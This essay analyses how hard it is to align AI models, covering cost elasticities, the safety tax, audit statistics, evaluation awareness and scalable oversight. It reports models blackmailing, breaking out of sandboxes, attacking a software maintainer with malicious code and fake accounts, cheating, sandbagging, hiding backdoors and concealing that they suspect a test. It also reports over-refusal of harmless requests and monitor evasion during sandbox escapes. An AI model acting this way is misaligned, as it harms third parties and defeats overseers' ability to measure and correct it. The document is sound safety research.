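A measure of alignment difficulty has to count only the effort that goes into alignment, which excludes RL for programming. That effort includes people's work as well as compute. The measure also has to hold the standard of behaviour fixed, because a developer can always reduce the effort by accepting worse behaviour. Finally, it has to allow comparisons between weak and strong models, since the main worry is what happens as models improve.

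### The least cost of a standard

Let ε be the highest rate of misbehaviour that a developer will accept on a stated set of tests, and let k be the capability of the finished model. Then

C(ε, k) = min { cost(m) : misbehaviour(m) ≤ ε and capability(m) ≥ k },

where m can be any known method of aligning the model. The capability condition stops a developer from meeting the standard with a model that refuses everything. Cost here means what alignment adds to a run that aims only at capability, so where training serves both purposes, only the extra counts.

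C is defined as a minimum because a wasteful method would otherwise make the problem look harder than it is. Any single experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on C. If no known method meets the standard, C has no finite value, even if the developer used very little compute trying to meet it.

How fast C grows with capability matters more than its level. With T as the total training compute of a model, the elasticity of alignment cost is

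E = (change in ln C) / (change in ln T).

In a hypothetical example, the compute needed to meet the standard rises from 10²³ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP from one year to the next, while total training compute doubles from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Alignment's share of the total rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, which looks negligible in both years, but the elasticity of alignment compute with respect to total compute is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

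Each doubling of training compute multiplies alignment's share by 2^(E − 1). The share stays constant if E is 1, falls if E is lower and rises if E is higher, which is why a value above 1 is the warning sign. With E = 2 the share doubles every time. The table compares this developer, A, with an equally imaginary developer B, which starts with a much larger share:

| | Elasticity | Share now | Share after seven more doublings |
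|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Developer B | 0.5 | 10% | 0.9% |

After an eighth doubling, developer A would need more than its whole budget for alignment, even though someone who saw only this year's shares would worry about developer B.

How far E exceeds 1 also matters. If E is 1.1, developer A's share would take about 70 doublings to reach 50%, so in practice it would never get there.

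Two years of data are a weak basis for an estimate. If the compute needed in the example were really 1.5 × 10²³ and 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, the elasticity would be about 0.8 and there would be no warning. Methods also improve. If alignment methods had become four times as efficient between the two models, the compute needed would have stayed at 10²³ FLOP and the measured elasticity would be zero, even though the newer model was harder to align by any given method. Applying one method to several models shows how the problem itself grows, while applying each year's best method shows whether developers are keeping up with it.

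Compute is also an imperfect stand-in for capability. Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better algorithms, and if a developer gets a more capable model from the same compute, C could rise while T stays the same. Recording C and T at each level of a capability score and comparing how they grow would be safer.

### Performance lost to safety training

Most published measurements of the alignment tax record lost performance, not compute. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two datasets for fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions answered with refusals. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and SafeChain has long chains of reasoning.

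| | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips and cut the model's accuracy by about half. An alignment method can therefore use almost no compute and still greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

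SafeChain reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal did, but it left the model giving far more harmful answers. One way to adjust for this is to divide the loss in accuracy by the reduction in harmful answers. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to measure how training a model on one value shifts its other values. Accuracy fell by 0.52 points for each one-point reduction in harmful answers with DirectRefusal, and by 0.24 points with SafeChain. These ratios don't show how much accuracy would fall if SafeChain reduced harmful answers to DirectRefusal's level, because removing the last few harmful answers may lower accuracy much more than removing the first few.

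Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, came closer to holding safety constant. They suspected that safety examples damaged reasoning because other models or people had written them, so they had the model reword the examples before training on them. With one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average safety score of 98.4% on three tests, whether it trained on the original or the reworded examples. Its reasoning accuracy fell by 36.7 points with the originals, from 57.8% to 21.1%, but by only 15.5 points with the reworded ones, to 42.3%.

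Both versions of that model still gave harmful answers to about 40% of the questions on a fourth test. A value of ε therefore means little unless the test used to measure it is specified.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, nearly eliminated the tax by limiting how much training could change the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each of the model's weight matrices, W, and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

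W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. With r = 1, models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters became about as safe as after full fine-tuning, and kept almost all their reasoning ability. The researchers think this works because refusal is a simple change and reasoning is a complex ability. It did not work when the aim was to preserve ordinary instruction-following.

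Xie and colleagues also tried a version of LoRA on their 7-billion-parameter model. With the original DirectRefusal examples, its safety score didn't change. With the reworded ones, the score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the untreated model's. Full fine-tuning on the original examples had lowered the same model's reasoning accuracy by 39 points. A measured tax therefore depends as much on the method as on the problem, and the lowest figure is the best guide to C.

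All three studies of reasoning models trained them to refuse harmful questions. Refusal is one of the easier behaviours to specify and check, so its tax could disappear while the tax on honest behaviour during long tasks remained high.

### How much data good behaviour takes

Another approach is to vary the amount of alignment data and measure how behaviour changes. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to raise their model's safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the model also began refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a test of such requests, it answered all of them before training and only 30% to 52% afterwards. A standard that covers only harmful answers would therefore make alignment appear to need almost no data.

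More data doesn't reliably help. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports harmfulness scores for four models after safety training on different numbers of examples. Two of them, on one test, show the pattern:

| Safety examples | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 9.2 |

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) raised the amount of one kind of harmful-request data from zero to 100,000 examples. Behaviour kept improving on that kind of request but soon stopped improving on another, and about 13,000 well-chosen examples gave good results overall. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding training prompts made performance noticeably worse, apparently because good prompts are scarce. A developer may therefore have used far more data than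 it needed.

These experiments often vary compute along with data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which tests methods on 100 to 63,094 preference pairs, warns that its larger datasets generally involve more training steps. Varying both together is suitable for estimating the total resources needed, but it can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training.

The most detailed figures for a commercial model come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. About the same amount of data reduced it to 3% when the answers also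 explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and about 85 million tokens of this data reduced it to 1%.

A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader audit, although the examples looked much less like the tests. The number of training tokens needed to reach a standard of about 1% fell 28-fold because the researchers had found better data. If Anthropic had stopped at its first dataset, the problem would have looked much harder.

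The same results give a rough idea of how much more data a stricter standard would require. Cutting misbehaviour from 3% to 1% took about three times as many tokens of the same kind of data. If that relationship held, getting from 1% to 0.01% would take a further hundredfold increase, to 8.5 billion tokens. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example on that many tokens would take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, still less than a thousandth of its pretraining compute. But this extrapolates from two rounded figures, and nobody knows whether more of the same data would remove the rarest failures.

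The amount of training data needed also depends on when it is used. *Alignment Pretraining* found that a small amount of text about well-behaved AI near the end of base-model training could work about as well as ten times as much spread throughout. Neither this study nor the one by Kutasov and colleagues shows how the amount of data a model needs changes with its size.

### One method across many model sizes

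To estimate an elasticity, researchers have to repeat the same alignment method on models of different sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) did this for adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. The models were classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, which sorted text into categories such as spam and not spam. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each example took more to process.

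Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used some of these results to fit a law for what he calls the alignment burden, the effort needed to meet a fixed safety target. It is nearly the same idea as C(ε, k), but for one method and one risk at a time:

B(N) = aNᵅ.

N is the number of parameters and α is the exponent to estimate. For spam classifiers, α was 0.60 for the compute needed to keep the success rate of attacks at or below 10%, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute for defensive training. Every base model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to model size. Defensive training compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

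This is encouraging, but the smaller models had more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably made defending them appear to take more compute and lowered the exponent. The final tests also used attacks with a fixed number of steps. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, attacks on a model of a given size succeeded more often. A standard that has to hold against stronger attackers each year would therefore take more compute to meet than Canale's exponent suggests.

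Canale then ran his own experiments on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He gave each model the same kind of LoRA training and recorded how many examples it needed to meet a target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. He also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in the instruction-tuned versions with up to 14 billion parameters. He adjusted the ranges to account for testing several behaviours at once.

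| Behaviour | Target | Exponent for compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | No estimate | Most runs never met the target |

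Larger models took relatively less compute to correct on false answers and risky preferences. Part of the advantage on false answers came from the largest model's low starting rate, which was only 12% before any correction. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (by a slightly different count) to 0.57.

A more common fault doesn't necessarily take more examples to correct. Before correction, the smallest model matched the user's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but larger models did not need more examples to correct this. Safety training with up to 4,096 examples failed to remove the unknown backdoor at four of the five model sizes, while developers who knew the trigger could remove it with 128 to 256, so most of the difficulty was in knowing what to look for. However, the backdoor was in a part of the model that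 the safety training couldn't edit, so natural faults might be easier to remove.

These exponents may also be too low for larger models. Canale's fitted slopes for false answers and risky preferences rose with size, and were close to 1 at 72 billion parameters. He proves that this must happen when the total cost is a sum of costs that grow at different constant rates. Suppose one risk costs 99x^0.5 and another costs x^1.5, where x is the size of the model and its training budget:

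| Size, x | Total cost | Cost divided by size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,990 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,009,900 | 101 |

Between sizes 1 and 100, the total grows with an average exponent of 0.65, so alignment seems to need less compute relative to size. By size 10,000, the faster-growing risk dominates the total and that relative reduction has disappeared. An average over many behaviours can therefore hide the one that will dominate at larger sizes.

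*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models benefited less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same. Developers may therefore have to improve the reward model as well as the model it trains, and include that work in C.

### Counting people as well as compute

Money is the simplest common unit for compute and human labour, although it hides some differences between them. InstructGPT's post-training took 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. At the chip speed and rental price in the worked example, with 40% utilisation, the compute would cost about $7,800 today. At an assumed $25 an hour, the feedback would cost $500,000, more than 60 times as much. Halving the compute would therefore barely change the cost of aligning the model.

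Expert labour is expensive and scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours each to propose ways to fix known faults, so one proposal could cost $1,200. The automated researchers worked in groups of five, cost about $4 an hour each, and overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comes to about $128 per group, excluding the cost of the chips used to train models.

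The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods while the people got only one attempt. Their winning score was also the best of about 150.

Finding a method can also take much more effort than using it. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create alignment data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% on an audit of ten known faults, compared with 72% for the released version.

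A developer can reuse a method on later models, so it makes sense to report the cost of discovering it separately from the cost of applying it to each model. The cost of checking the result also needs its own entry. In Canale's experiments, evaluation took 45% to 71% of chip time for models with 3 billion or more parameters. He did not count the work of finding the faults.

Deciding what behaviour to train for has no obvious price, since hiring a hundred more people might not improve the decision. A developer could record how many people worked on such questions, their expertise, how long they took and which questions were unresolved at release.

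### What developers would have to publish

Kaplan compared four Claude models by giving each the same post-training and measuring how well it behaved. To estimate an elasticity, Anthropic would instead have to keep giving each model alignment training until it met the same standard of behaviour, then report how much each one needed. The models would have to meet the standard at the end of all their training, since later fine-tuning can weaken earlier safeguards.

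For each model, a developer would need to publish:

- the tests, the acceptable failure rate and the strength of any attacks;
- the rate of misbehaviour before alignment training and at several points during it;
- the compute for training, generating data, failed attempts and evaluation;
- hours of work by contractors, researchers and outside experts;
- capability and refusals of harmless requests, before and after.

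Rerunning last year's method on this year's model would help to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of a harder problem. The developer should also report cases where a method never meets the standard, because leaving them out would remove the hardest problems from the estimate.

Canale calculates that a study of five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range would need to measure the cost at each size to within about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1. To reach that precision, developers would have to repeat training runs at every size, which may be affordable for small models but not for the largest.

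Outsiders would also need to keep some tests secret, or developers could meet the standard by training their models on them. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

Commercial secrecy doesn't have to rule out all of this. An elasticity depends only on ratios, so a developer could give an auditor the actual figures and publish only that its alignment cost rose fourfold while its training compute doubled.

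## Measuring what is still wrong after training

The amount of compute needed to reach a fixed standard of behaviour is informative only if people can tell whether a model has reached it. They also need to know what is still wrong with the model after training.

### How an automated audit produces a score

In an automated audit, an auditing model works from a written scenario. It simulates the people and tools around the model being tested and changes its approach as it goes. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of traits. Anthropic groups the results under headings such as cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusal to cooperate, and misleading users.

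The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, covered about 30 traits in 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, part of a set of notes on the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the model scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same notes.

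An average like this doesn't show how often a model fails or how badly. A score of 1.4 could come from a model with a widespread but mild fault, where 40% of sessions scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or from a model that did something terrible in about a hundred sessions, where 4.4% scored 10 and the rest scored 1.

Scores from different audits are also hard to compare. In Kaplan's comparison of four models, Fable 5.2 had the best misalignment score, 2.67, which is much worse than Mythos Preview's 1.4. The two figures probably come from different scenarios, and a developer that uses harder scenarios will get worse scores from an equally well-behaved model.

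### Better scores and higher risk

Comparisons within one audit are safer, and Anthropic's show uneven progress. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" (*Section 4a* of the notes), then judged Mythos 5 slightly behind it and roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. On the automated audit, Anthropic found Opus 5 its most aligned model to date but reported a slight regression with Mythos 5.1.

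Over the same period, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Risk can rise even as alignment improves. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If the failure rate halves and each failure does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees.

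Mythos 5 shows that a model with good overall test results can still behave badly. It had done better in Anthropic's tests than nearly every earlier Claude model. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing its hacking abilities, the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm.

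### From 39% to 3%

Mythos 5 also did badly in a narrower test. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and deliberately weakened it. It then counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results:

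| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between the last two could be chance. Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios for each model to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points at these rates. But the fall from 39% is far too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size.

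The twelvefold drop in sandbox violations within months is more likely to reflect greater effort than easier alignment. Several Claude models had broken into outside systems that summer, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to work on this fault in particular. Alignment could also have become easier if stronger base models learn more from the same alignment training, as Kaplan believes. But Fable 5.2's audit score was only 16% lower than Haiku 5.5's, so it would be surprising if the same effect had reduced sandbox violations so sharply.

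Anthropic may also have trained its models on situations that resemble the test, as it did with Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. Some evidence suggests that the improvement is narrow. Opus 5.5 almost stopped leaving the sandbox, but it cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's benchmark. The two tests differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that Anthropic trained towards its own test. A better check would use kinds of boundaries that the developer's training didn't cover, such as a spending limit or a colleague's private messages.

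Even a fall that holds in every setting would tell us little about difficulty unless we also knew how much effort it took. If Anthropic used twenty times as much labour and compute on the problem as it had for Mythos 5, the 3.1% is evidence that effort reduces the problem but that a lot of it is needed. The same 3.1% would be evidence of a much easier problem if Anthropic only changed one dataset in an afternoon.

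### Tendencies in base models

Researchers can exclude the effect of the developer's alignment effort from the comparison by testing base models, which no one has yet tried to align. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 base models on three collections of text, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP per model. They then gave the models 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour and recorded the average probability each model assigned to the risky answers.

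As pretraining compute grew, the models became more inclined to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. They did not become more inclined towards scheming or incorrigibility, which means resisting correction. For each tenfold increase in compute, the changes in percentage points were:

| Pretraining text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 0.00 | −0.03 |
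| Filtered web pages | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Web pages and synthetic text | +0.02 | −0.39 |

This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a larger base model doesn't automatically give post-training more hostile tendencies to remove. But nearly all the probabilities were between 49% and 53%, so the models were close to guessing. Even if the steepest decline continued for another six tenfold increases in compute, up to 10²⁶ FLOP, incorrigibility would fall by only 2.3 points. Endorsing a statement is also very different from acting on it. Held and colleagues left the effects of post-training to future work.

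Their method may prove more useful than these particular results. A relative scaling law tracks the ratio between two error rates:

G(F) = γF^Δβ,

where F is compute, γ is the ratio at the start and Δβ is the difference between the rates at which the two errors shrink. Applied to finished models, it would show which faults are falling behind. Suppose that two faults each occur in 10% of tests, and that every tenfold increase in compute halves the first but reduces the second by only a fifth. After three such increases the first is down to 1.25% and the second to 5.1%. The average has fallen by two thirds, which looks like steady progress, and the stubborn fault now makes up 80% of what is left.

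### The price of one in a million

Rates of a few per cent are easy to measure. A model that people use hundreds of millions of times a day needs a far lower rate for serious misbehaviour, and the statistics for that are simple. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes all n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

A model with a small failure rate p has about an e^(−np) chance of passing all n independent tests. This chance drops to 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so if a model passes all n tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

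At 50,000 tokens each, three million tests come to 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens. For the model in the worked example, with 100 billion active parameters, generating them takes

2 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹¹) = 3 × 10²² FLOP,

or a three-hundredth of its pretraining compute. With the chip price and the 5% utilisation assumed earlier, the bill is about $330,000. An auditing model and a judge of the same size might triple it. Large developers can easily afford this, though one in a billion would take a thousand times as much, which is more than three times the compute for pretraining.

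Anthropic has already reviewed transcripts on this scale. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents already known and no others as severe.

All four had happened in tests built by one outside partner. This is a problem because the formula assumes independent tests. If a developer writes 1,000 scenarios and runs 3,000 variants of each, the variants of one scenario will tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, three million tests provide as much information as about 10,000 independent ones, and the bound weakens from one in a million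 to about one in 3,300.

The judge's mistakes weaken the bound further. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles, and if it can't recognise a certain kind of failure, there is no bound on that kind. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations and checked it against examples that people had found by hand, but still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. False alarms also take time to review. If the judge wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand, three million tests produce 3,000 false alarms, which take 500 hours to read at ten minutes each.

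Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. If 0.1% of real tasks are of a kind that no test covers, the model could fail all of them, and its true failure rate could be a thousand times the developer's bound.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice the difference between tests and real use, which makes test results awkward to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports results from its tests of unreleased models. In one test, according to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

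Anthropic has a stricter measure of evaluation awareness, which counts an audit transcript only if the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, not if it merely considered the possibility. An AI investigator examines the model's internal states for each transcript, and a judge scores what it finds. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness affected 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

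The choice between these measures makes an enormous difference to what a test result can show. Let a be the share of test episodes that awareness affects, and let the model misbehave at rate r₁ in those episodes and r₂ in the others. The rate that the developer observes is

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so r₁ is zero and r₂ is r/(1 − a). With the 3.1% rate from the sandbox test, r₂ is at most 5.4% if a is 43%, but could be as high as 78% if a is 96%. Neither awareness figure comes from the sandbox test, so these results are illustrations, but they show that r₂ can be high despite a low overall rate of misbehaviour if the model often suspects a test.

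The 78% figure is surely far too pessimistic. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when told it was in a benchmark. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) If suspicion had the same effect in Anthropic's sandbox, the rate without suspicion would be about 15%, still well below Mythos 5's 39%. An effect of that size could explain some of the improvement but not all of it.

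XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic measures how common evaluation awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, not even the direction.

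Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, so it isn't obvious which way suspicion biases the results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse any behaviour in a test by writing that the situation wasn't real.

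Earlier experiments suggest the opposite. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. Awareness also rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models trained with RL. These models reasoned about what the grader would reward and searched for files with names like "grader.py". If RL teaches models to look for the grader, the training that raises post-training's share of compute also makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to measure.

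Counting how often a model says it suspects a test would miss much of its evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous model, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Judged by disclosures alone, awareness would have seemed to fall by about four fifths.

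Test awareness also varies by scenario. In about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the rate spiked in scenarios about resisting shutdown and long independent work, where a falsely reassuring test result would be most dangerous.

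### Judges weaker than the models they judge

An audit also depends on the judge keeping up with the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by treating oversight as a contest. They had language models play four games in opposing roles. In one, Backdoor Code, a model hides a flaw in a program and another tries to find it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a lead of D points wins with probability

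1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in 11.

Each model got a general rating and a separate one for each role. The role ratings rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, between a floor where a model can't do the job at all and a ceiling where extra ability no longer helps. If the line is steeper for hiding flaws than for finding them, a judge that gains as much general ability as the model it audits still falls behind, and audit scores become less trustworthy each year.

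Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, they calculated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in a wargame.

Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. If the overseer's easier role gives it a 400-point advantage, a single step of 400 points succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

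These games have clear winners and the models in them are now old, so the percentages don't carry over to current audits. UK AISI recently ran more realistic experiments, in which it asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model identified only by the code name DERWENT. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, even though the tested version lacked its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

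Anthropic's test measured how often a model leaves the sandbox, and UK AISI's measured how well it avoids detection when told to leave. The product of the two is closer to what matters for safety. Mythos 5 left the sandbox 39% of the time, so if it would have escaped notice in 15% of those cases, its undetected rate is 5.9%. For Mythos 5.2, which left 3.1% of the time, a 45% chance of escaping notice gives an undetected rate of 1.4%. The undetected rate then falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the overall rate of leaving falls to about a twelfth. If Mythos 5 would have escaped notice only 3.6% of the time, the undetected rate would not have improved. The two tests used different sandboxes, so this is only a rough version of a calculation that a developer could do properly with its own tests.

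Reading a model's reasoning would help a monitor, but that is getting harder as well. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

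### Planting faults to test the auditors

Developers can estimate how much their audits miss by planting a fault and asking auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. The share of planted faults that auditors find estimates their sensitivity, which is the number missing from the testing bound. A precise estimate takes many exercises. If auditors find eight faults out of ten, their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

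Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing exercise at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever reward models mistakenly favour, and to conceal this, then gave it to four teams. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. Outside auditors often have no more access than the fourth team did.

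Auditors did worse in a later exercise. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other team couldn't reliably tell which. Further training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.
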